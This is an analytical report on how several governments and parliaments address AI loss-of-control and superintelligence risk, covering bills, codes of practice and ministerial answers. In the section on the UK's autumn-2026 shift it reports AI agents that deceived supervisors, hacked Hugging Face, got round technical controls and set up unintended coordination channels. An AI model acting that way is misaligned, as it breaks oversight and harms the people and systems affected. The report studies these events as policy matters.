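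Bessent made the claim in an interview, where he was reporting what two other people had agreed, and he did not define "involved". A person could be involved by approving every strike, or by switching on a system in the morning that then chooses its own targets all day. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered far less, but the White House published a written account of it.

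### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, took the opposite view from Trump. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech. Neither man belongs to the administration, so the bill is evidence of opposition in Congress rather than of the official US position.

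*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents loss of control as the main argument for a ban. The sponsors cited the OpenAI incident, which they said the company took nearly two weeks to discover, and similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. They also quoted the three companies' past promises to stop or delay development if it became unsafe, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

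In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. A system could meet the second definition even if it performed poorly at many other tasks.

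The first definition is much looser than the usual one, because it requires a system only to "match" humans on "a broad range" of tasks, not "exceed" them on "nearly every" task. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, a stricter definition than the summary's. A court would have to apply the text, and the difference might decide whether the leading models of 2026 were already illegal.

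The main provisions would work as follows:

1. Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and the ban would be permanent.
2. Work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, would stop at once.
3. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.
4. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, would submit plans before development, and would need approval before public release.
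5. People who broke the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning compulsory dissolution.

Opponents of a regulator often deny it staff or money, but under the third provision, doing so would prolong the pause.

Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors' best evidence that action is urgent is that AI agents have deceived their supervisors, which is also evidence that the bill covers existing products. The sponsors could reply that they intend it to cover them. Their summary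 says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests trying to repair systems before destroying them. But if they do intend this, the bill's supporters need to defend regulating the AI people use now as well as superintelligence.

Another dispute is whether America should impose a pause before reaching an international agreement. Critics told Casar that it shouldn't, since China could carry on. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would not wait for one. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison only partly supports his case, because Reagan did not stop building missiles before he negotiated.

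Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach". If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. In Kingdon's terms, the sponsors have added a proposal to the policy stream and are waiting for the politics to change.

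### China: from "controllable" to "loss of control"

Xi devoted a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to AI on 25 April 2025. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, he said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable".

In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can mean that people can stop a system, that the state can supervise what it produces, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. Xi had also used the same three adjectives at a similar session in 2018, before the present systems existed, so the word is limited evidence of his views on them. His public call in Washington for AI to remain "under human control", which Mills reported, is much clearer.

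Chinese technical bodies have been more explicit. In September 2025 a national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre published *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The first version, in 2024, had already described a future in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The second made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and linked it to human survival. It gave no likelihood for this danger and listed it alongside bias, data leaks, fraud and many other problems. The framework is guidance, but the committee can turn parts of it into technical standards.

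China's binding rules reflect different priorities. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have to prevent it from producing content the state prohibits, and since September 2025 they have had to label what it generates. These rules cover fraud, deception and political control of information. No comparable rule requires developers to show that people could shut down an advanced model.

China may pass more laws on AI. On 3 November 2026 its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The commitment has no date, and caution is warranted because the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law but the plan for 2025 did not.

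The same month, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

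### How analysts rank Chinese texts

"Authoritative" has a particular meaning in the study of Chinese politics. Because the Party controls what official outlets publish, analysts ask how high in the system someone must have approved a text. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, explained how to do this for warnings about the use of force, and Michael Swaine, another specialist, has sorted statements on foreign policy into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative ones. Applied to AI, their approach gives roughly this order:

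- Speeches by Xi and formal decisions of the Party's Central Committee come first, because every other body has to follow them.
- Laws and documents from the State Council, China's cabinet, state what the government will do. Announcements by a ministry or the planning agency carry less weight but often contain more detail.
- Editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, speak for the leadership. Its columns under certain collective pen names are a step lower.
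- Articles by named scholars or officials usually show which opinions are acceptable, even in a leading journal.

*Qiushi* is hard to place in the ranking because the Central Committee publishes it but its articles vary in authority. It often opens with a speech by Xi, which has his authority wherever it appears. The journal's editors approve the other essays, whose rank depends on who signed them. The November essay therefore shows that warning about human survival has become respectable within the Party, but it does not commit the government to anything.

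The essay's subject is also a reason to read it cautiously. China wants a larger part in writing global rules for AI, and describing the danger as grave strengthens its case for new international bodies, though the warning can still be sincere. China's diplomacy otherwise stresses access to AI. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). In the same report, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, rather than to a shared worry about control.

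### The European Union: duties without a forecast

The European Union has turned concern about advanced AI into law more fully than the other governments discussed here. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, creates the category of *systemic risk*. Roughly, this is a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, significantly affects the European market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The effect on the market may come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

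The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders-Casar pause would begin at the same threshold. A European developer above it does not have to pause, but must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Loss of control appears in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and not in the definition itself. Legislators copied the Bletchley Declaration's wording on "issues of control" there and added the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

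The code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025 is much more direct. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Loss of control here means that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike Bengio and colleagues' definition, this one includes cases that people could easily reverse. The experts listed possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

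A signatory has to decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and then measure the model against that level. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. Developers have to investigate whether or not EU officials expect a disaster, so the procedure does not depend on agreement about how likely one is. The obvious weakness is that companies set their own acceptable levels, although the Commission's AI Office reviews them. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse still have duties under the Act, which gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

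Most of the AI Act is nevertheless about present harms. The first rules to apply, in February 2025, banned practices such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act's longest chapters cover "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit and policing.

Commission leaders have meanwhile talked more about competitiveness than about extinction. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a budget conference that officials once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, not for stricter safety rules. A group of scientists later asked her to retract it because they thought it was based on AI companies' marketing. In her State of the Union speech in September 2025, she presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence. She had read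 the extinction statement to the same parliament two years earlier.

The Commission's resolve on regulation weakened too. In July 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies that wanted the AI Act delayed that there would be "no pause". In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months, while leaving the duties on systemic risk in place. Under pressure from industry, it chose to delay protections against discrimination in hiring and lending rather than those against more remote dangers, which governments might be expected to drop first. This was probably because the high-risk rules applied to far more businesses and their technical standards were late.

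National leaders in Europe don't all share the Commission's emphasis. Borenstein reports that at the UN in September 2026, Emmanuel Macron focused on protecting children, while President Alexander Stubb of Finland said that humans "can and should be in the driver's seat" and favored cooperation over competition or a slowdown.

### India: access before restraint

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Narendra Modi said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to "our collective future". He denied that such machines would decide what happened, which is the point in dispute, but not that they might exist. He gave more attention to jobs, and argued that technology changes the nature of work without eliminating it.

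In November 2025 India's electronics and information technology ministry published its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which list loss of control as a risk alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency and threats to national security. The ministry did not estimate how likely loss of control is, and it saw no present need for a separate AI law. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

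India's spending and rules reflect the same priorities. The government subsidises computing power so that start-ups and universities can use chips they could not otherwise afford. In February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit, it issued rules requiring labels on synthetic media and, in many cases, the removal of unlawful content within three hours of an order. It also has an AI safety institute, organised as a network of research institutions. Spending on access is a reasonable response to the danger of being left out, and India's relative silence on loss of control does not show that it is ignorant of the subject.

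### South Korea: a high threshold and low fines

South Korea has an unusually good record for a middle power, because its president has spoken about extreme risk and its parliament has passed a general AI law. President Lee Jae-myung chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, where he compared the technology to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people or become a companion they love. The comparison, which he took from Hinton, makes the danger vivid but doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely.

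The law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its duties concern present harms. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage risks and provide human oversight for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Separate duties require them to identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle of the most powerful systems. These duties begin at 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. When the law took effect, officials indicated that no existing model met the conditions.

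The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The budget is a better guide to the government's priorities. Lee asked for about 10 trillion won of AI spending in 2026, around three times the previous year's figure, as part of a plan to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

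| Government | Does it name loss of control? | How likely does it say this is? | Which harms come first? | What action is attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | As a research problem in 2025; Trump mocked fears of catastrophe in 2026 | No estimate; Trump implied that it was negligible | Losing to China; weapons and cyberattacks | Research and voluntary testing; a dialogue and incident channel with China |
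| China | Yes, in the safety framework and *Qiushi* | No estimate; *Qiushi* warned of early signs | Prohibited or deceptive content | Binding content rules; safety guidance; faster legislation, without a date |
| European Union | Yes, in the code of practice | No estimate; developers must assess it anyway | Manipulation, surveillance and discrimination | Binding duties on advanced models, with large fines; proposed delay to high-risk rules |
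| India | Yes, in a list of risks | No estimate | Exclusion from AI; deepfakes | Subsidised computing; labelling and removal rules; no general AI law |
| South Korea | Through Lee's tiger cub | No estimate | Harmful decisions in health, hiring and lending | A general law with small fines; a much larger AI budget |

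## What do parliamentary questions and answers reveal?

Ministers have to put something on the record in reply to parliamentary questions, even on subjects they might prefer to avoid, whereas presidents and prime ministers choose when to give a speech and what to leave out. In late 2025 British MPs and peers asked four written questions about superintelligence, and ministers used the same sentence in all four answers. Knowing how officials produce such answers helps in judging how much that sentence reveals.

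### How a written question gets an answer

On 24 October 2025 Parallel Parliament listed a new question from Baroness Eaton, a Conservative peer. She wanted to know whether the government had conducted a risk assessment of the potential impact of superintelligent AI on national security. Her question became HL11310, where "HL" stands for House of Lords. The Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work*, which is for civil servants, describes most of what happens to a question like hers:

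1. The member tables the question, meaning that she submits it to Parliament's clerks. A peer can table six a day. An MP can table 20 a day online and any number on paper.
2. The clerks check that it follows the rules and allocate it to a department. If another department is responsible for the subject, the two can agree a transfer.
3. The department's parliamentary team passes it to officials. Policy officials write much of the draft, according to the Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021), though analysts and lawyers may help. They can decline to answer if finding the information would cost more than £850.
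4. A minister approves the draft and takes responsibility for its accuracy. Officials may attach private advice, which can include guesses about the member's political motives.
5. The department uploads the answer, and Parliament publishes it online.

Baroness Eaton received her answer on 7 November, ten working days after she asked, which is the formal limit in the Lords. Two later answers on superintelligence also came on the tenth day.

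Nobody in Parliament checks whether an answer deals with the question. In the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Farrah Bhatti, the principal clerk of the Commons Table Office, explained that her staff have authority over questions but none over answers. Under the government's guide, officials should answer the question asked "rather than rehearsing existing policy lines", but a member who receives a policy line anyway can only ask again, complain in the chamber or try another route. Alex Burghart, a Conservative front-bencher, told the committee that his party had been asking for about five months how the government had spent money on refurbishing Downing Street. It got the details only after making a freedom of information request, which any member of the public could have made.

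For oral questions in the Commons, each department takes a turn about every five weeks, and a computer puts the questions in random order. The minister gives a prepared reply, and the MP can then ask a follow-up that the minister has not seen. In the Lords, peers ask the government as a whole four questions a day, with up to ten minutes for each. The first reply should not exceed 75 words, and other peers can then join in. The first reply is therefore usually prepared about as carefully as a written answer, while later replies reveal more about what a minister will say without a prepared text.

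They also contain more slips. According to transcripts on Westminster Brief, a minister told peers in a debate on 8 January 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and on 3 February Lord Leong said that it had carried out more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months". He was probably using the same figure, but his version makes AISI seem to work much faster.

Members sometimes use a written question to clarify a spoken reply. The website of Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, includes a question about where the government had published the "SPACE framework" that Lord Leong had mentioned on 3 February. The Westminster Brief transcript doesn't mention this framework and has "principals-based approach" at the matching point, so the question may have been based on a transcription error.

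### Why legislators ask, and what a count can measure

Political scientists usually say that legislators ask questions to get information, attract publicity, put pressure on the government, and serve their constituents or a cause. The official purpose, as Bhatti quoted it from Parliament's rulebook, *Erskine May*, is "to obtain information or press for action". Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrat chief whip, told the Procedure Committee that her colleagues want facts and value the guarantee of a reply, but also use questions to drive campaigns. Sir Alan Campbell, the leader of the House of Commons, recalled in evidence published by UK Parliament that he had also used questions to campaign when he was a backbencher.

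*Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), evidence from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, also points to a less flattering motive for asking questions. Websites such as TheyWorkForYou publish how many questions each MP asks, which gives MPs a reason to ask more, whatever the answers are like.

A member can have more than one of these motives for asking a question. Baroness Eaton asked for a fact, but if the minister had admitted that there had been no risk assessment, she would also have had a good argument for one. Even an evasive answer can help a campaigner, who can then quote a minister on the subject.

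A count of questions measures how active members are. It can't measure how concerned the government is, because ministers have to answer whatever members ask. Ministers might mention superintelligence more often only because members ask about it more often. The count is also a poor guide to how concerned Parliament is as a whole. The Hansard Society found that MPs tabled an average of 296 written questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025. If questions about AI had doubled over that period, their share of all questions would not have grown. Ten MPs asked 22% of all the questions in that half-year. Labour MPs who asked any averaged 34 each, compared with 124 for MPs outside the governing party, so a count mostly reflects the interests of the opposition.

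The rules and how clerks apply them also affect the numbers. Clerks used to query about a quarter of the questions MPs submitted, but in the session that began in 2026 they queried only 6%. Nick Beech, Bhatti's colleague, said they chose to do this in response to the volume of questions, without any change in the rules. If a department refuses to answer on a subject, for example because of national security, the clerks stop accepting questions to it on that subject until the block lifts or the session ends. A subject could therefore disappear from the count because it is sensitive.

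Anyone using counts of parliamentary questions about AI should at least divide them by the total number of questions, count how many different people asked them, and check whether those people come from more than one party. Reading the answers is usually more informative.

### One sentence in four answers

Ministers used the same sentence in four answers. They acknowledged considerable debate and uncertainty about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and added that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". The table compares these answers with one from the Foreign Office nine months later.

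| Answer | What the member asked | Stock sentence? | What else the minister wrote | What the minister left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL11310, 7 November 2025 | Has the government assessed the risk of superintelligence to national security? | Yes | AISI studies weapons, fraud and loss of control, with experts and companies | Whether there was a risk assessment |
| HL11455, 12 November 2025 | What legal powers over dangerous superintelligence is it considering? | Yes | Existing rules already apply; further steps "where required" | Which powers, if any |
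| Commons 94824, 3 December 2025 | How is it monitoring superintelligence and ensuring appropriate regulation? | Yes | AISI studies weapons and loss of control; further steps "where required" | What the regulation would be |
| HL12651, 17 December 2025 | What assessment has it made of the risks of superintelligence? | Yes | The text of 3 December, without the further steps | What any assessment had found |
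| HL3440, 28 September 2026 | What is it discussing with other governments about regulating superintelligence? | No | AI brings "serious risks"; AISI works with its foreign counterparts | Whether it had discussed regulation at all |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. The answer of 17 December doesn't mention further steps, but Lord Robathan had asked about an assessment of the risks, and the two answers that do mention them both replied to questions about regulation. The omission therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the government was retreating from legislation. Fraud is included in the description of AISI's work on 7 November but not in December, perhaps because somebody shortened the paragraph.

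Repetition isn't necessarily evasive either. Consistent wording makes ministers less likely to contradict each other, and the guide allows officials to refer members to an earlier answer when the question is the same. But these questions differed. One asked for a yes or no and another for a list of powers, yet both members received a description of the government's general approach. In Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), Campbell says the growing volume of questions inevitably affects the quality of answers. A heavy workload could explain why officials reused old paragraphs, but not why they avoided a yes or no, which would have been quicker to write.

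A minister who uses the stock sentence can no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but has not promised to do anything about it.

The government gave a more concrete answer when asked about loss of control rather than superintelligence. On the same day as the answer to Lord Robathan, Narayan replied to an MP who had asked about AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". He wrote that loss of control warranted close attention and pointed to AISI's Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend (Parallel Parliament has the text). Officials seem to have kept one set of paragraphs for superintelligence and another for loss of control. A search for "superintelligence" alone would therefore miss the only written answer of late 2025 in which a minister gave a funding figure for work on the problem.

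The Foreign Office answer of September 2026 is harder to interpret. Lord Goldsmith tabled the question four days after the ministerial statement of 7 September. Lord Wood of Anfield replied that AI's advancing capabilities "bring serious risks", whereas the earlier answers had said only that they *may* present new ones. Yet he dropped the earlier wording on the most extreme risk and did not mention superintelligence, although Lord Goldsmith had asked about it by name. The new wording could reflect a change of policy, but the earlier answers came from the technology department, and the Foreign Office may just have been using different prepared text.

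No written answer on superintelligence from 2023 or 2024 has come to light to serve as a baseline. The earliest known use of the stock sentence is in the answer to Baroness Eaton. Officials may have written it that autumn because they had become more worried, or they may have been using something similar for years. The nearest substitute for a baseline is Sunak's speech of October 2023. He was more specific about losing control of AI than ministers were in 2025, but a prime minister has more room for detail in a major speech than an official has in a three-paragraph answer.

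### What ministers added when they spoke

In the Lords, ministers kept the first half of the stock sentence, which mentions a debate, but changed what the debate was about. On 8 January 2026 the minister told peers that people were debating the timelines for general intelligence and superintelligence, which suggests that both will arrive eventually. On 26 January Baroness Lloyd said that people were debating whether superintelligence was achievable at all. On 3 February Lord Leong mentioned a debate without giving its subject. None of the three statements included the second half, that the possibility must be taken seriously.

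The forecast for 2030 also changed. On 8 January the minister said that some experts believed *general intelligence* could arrive by then. In the 3 February reply that Baroness Berger misread, this had become a belief that AI could *exceed* people by 2030, rather than match them.

The follow-up questions were sharper than the written ones, and they usually got less relevant replies. On 26 January Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not published the consultation they had promised. Parallel Parliament records Baroness Lloyd's reply that she would keep peers updated "should and when" the government brought one forward. The word "should" turned a promised consultation into a possible one. Lord St John of Bletso then asked what risks superintelligence posed to the economy and the labour market, as distinct from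 those of generative AI. She told him that AISI was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control, which did not address the economy or the labour market.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an ethical commission like the one Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s on human fertilisation and embryology. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days. Baroness Harding argued that AISI studies what AI models do, and that somebody should decide what they ought to do. Baroness Lloyd praised AISI's research but neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

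On 3 February a peer asked whether Britain might copy California's requirement that developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Lord Leong replied by describing plans to support small businesses and give ten million people AI skills by 2030.

The minister who spoke on 8 January revealed more about legislation in a few unscripted sentences than all four written answers did. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. The minister did not directly address any of these requests. But when another peer interrupted to ask whether regulating only the uses of AI gave developers a free pass, he admitted that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He added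 that "personally" he thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. Kendall had said something similar to a Commons committee the month before.

Ministers could also answer questions about future risks by discussing present harms. On 20 May 2026, in an exchange on Westminster Brief, an MP told Narayan that scientists were warning of existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats, and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. Narayan cited rules on how people use AI, new powers over chatbots and illegal content, and the work of AISI. He did not mention existential risk or say whether the voluntary system was sufficient. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that the law already made some of the images illegal and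 that he had "ongoing conversations on further policy". Her question suggests that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction sometimes want the same policy, in this case compulsory testing.

### Did ControlAI prompt the questions?

Three peers acknowledged help from the campaign group ControlAI in debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax thanked the group for its support in preparing his speech. Another peer in the same debate relied on "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" for the claim that no technical solution was in sight. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked the group for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

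There is no comparable evidence for the four written questions, but that doesn't prove much, because a written question has no room for acknowledgements. The MP's question about control repeats a phrase about "non-human" systems from a speech by McCallum, the head of MI5. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt quoted the same phrase, and all three may have got it from a ControlAI briefing. But the speech was public, and Baroness Eaton tabled her question in the month he gave it, so these members could equally have been reacting to the speech itself.

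Outside help of this kind is normal. Chamberlain told the Procedure Committee that charities and other groups see suggesting questions as a key part of their work with parliamentarians. She said members are responsible for considering the questions before submitting them, and she and Burghart both insisted that members make the final decision.

Not all the peers who spoke in Lord Hunt's debate had adopted ControlAI's position. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, thought a moratorium and binding international rules were the only hope. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, concluded after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred an ethical commission and a consultation on compelling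 companies to open their models for testing. Lord Stevenson, from Lord Hunt's party, wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

ControlAI therefore helped to get superintelligence discussed in the Lords, but did not secure agreement on a ban. It may also have prompted some of the written questions. If so, the number of times ministers mentioned superintelligence reflects the reach of its campaign as well as Parliament's interest.

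### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

A few exchanges in Westminster can't show how legislators elsewhere talk about AI, and large comparisons are rare. *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* (Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro, 2020) reviewed 61 studies that used computers to analyse legislators' opinions. Nearly all covered a single legislature, and half used the US Congress.

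In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed the discussion of AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They did not study what legislators say about extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, so their results can't settle how seriously parliaments take those risks. For Britain they used only speeches in the Commons chamber and therefore included none of the exchanges described above.

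They first searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in each language, which returned 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover ones they had missed. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the speeches that connected AI with work and to classify each by whether the speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker proposed. They withheld the speaker's party family from the model so that it could not infer a politician's opinion from their politics.

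This left 5,317 speeches. To check the model, a researcher classified 538 speeches by hand and agreed with the model about relevance in 97.8% of cases. A second person agreed with the model on 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. These are good results, although the figures for individual responses are less certain than the figure for relevance.

Only about one speech in 285 dealt with AI and work, but the proportion was rising. Speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from roughly 0.2% of all speeches to 0.6%. Extinction by AI cannot have come up in much more than 1.7% of speeches even in 2026, and the true share must be far lower, since that 1.7% also includes speeches about jobs, deepfakes, defence and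 every other AI topic.

Scholars of automation have generally expected politicians to argue about how to compensate the people who lose their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg found almost no such argument:

| Proposed response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Enabling AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating those who lose out | 2.3% |

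More than a third of the second category concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, and only 13% concerned matters such as algorithmic management and human oversight, so the category is less about control than its name suggests. The figure for compensation may be low simply because few people at the time could say they had lost a job to AI, which left politicians with no large group to compensate.

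Parties differed most over whether AI was a threat or an opportunity for workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten by the radical left described a threat, while 80% to 86% of those by liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because other research has found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

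Members of governing parties were also more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition members more often described it as a threat and favoured regulation. The gap remained after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the ideological differences. They do not claim that entering government causes politicians to change their language, though that would be a natural result, since governments, unlike oppositions, have to answer for economic growth.

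British politicians have largely followed this pattern. The Conservatives resisted quick regulation while they were in government, but in January 2026, after the party had moved into opposition, one of Lord Fairfax's Conservative colleagues complained that Labour had stalled on binding rules and left businesses uncertain. Labour had moved the other way, first promising those rules and later declining to say when it would consult on them.

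## Why did the British government change its tone in autumn 2026?

In late 2025 British ministers answered written questions about superintelligence with a stock sentence about debate and uncertainty. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told MPs that AI was at a tipping point and could become "a technology that creates significant harm", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Within two days his AI minister had suggested that he was worried about human extinction. The government changed its tone in steps, and their order helps to test explanations, because an event cannot have caused a step that came before it.

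### The summer's incidents

During the summer of 2026, several AI agents did things their operators had not intended. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI also reported incidents. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. When AISI detected the problem, it stopped the work concerned, investigated and published the results.

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whom Burnham had recently invited to attend cabinet. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the OpenAI incident implied for Britain's safety framework, which incidents companies had to report, how far the government trusted their testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford,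 a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament the following Monday, Narayan (2026) described agents that had got round technical controls, entered real computer systems, set up unintended channels to coordinate with one another, and tried to get people to act for them. But he said all the incidents had happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and he thought existing good practice, with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented" them.

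Later in the statement Narayan said that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber-security standards. If both remarks are right, safety depended mainly on the people running the agents, since meeting the standards had not protected those organisations. That is an argument for rules on developers, but Narayan proposed none. He said the government would consider changes to its cyber-security guidance and to a forthcoming statutory code, and he did not answer Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments.

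He may not have been replying to her. She had given him until 18 September, and officials are unlikely to have written a long statement with spending figures from several programmes in one weekend.

Another committee was having trouble getting answers. On the day of the statement, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that the meeting it requested in July had not been confirmed until that week.

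### A ban that the government refused

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that ControlAI had written it. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also create powers to monitor and control AI development. Sanders and Casar had announced their American bill five days earlier, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, treated the two as part of the same movement.

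The government declined to support Sobel. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was still open to narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

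Burnham also faced questions in the Commons that month. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If the report was right, AISI, the government's main source of evidence about advanced AI, relied on companies to share their models voluntarily.

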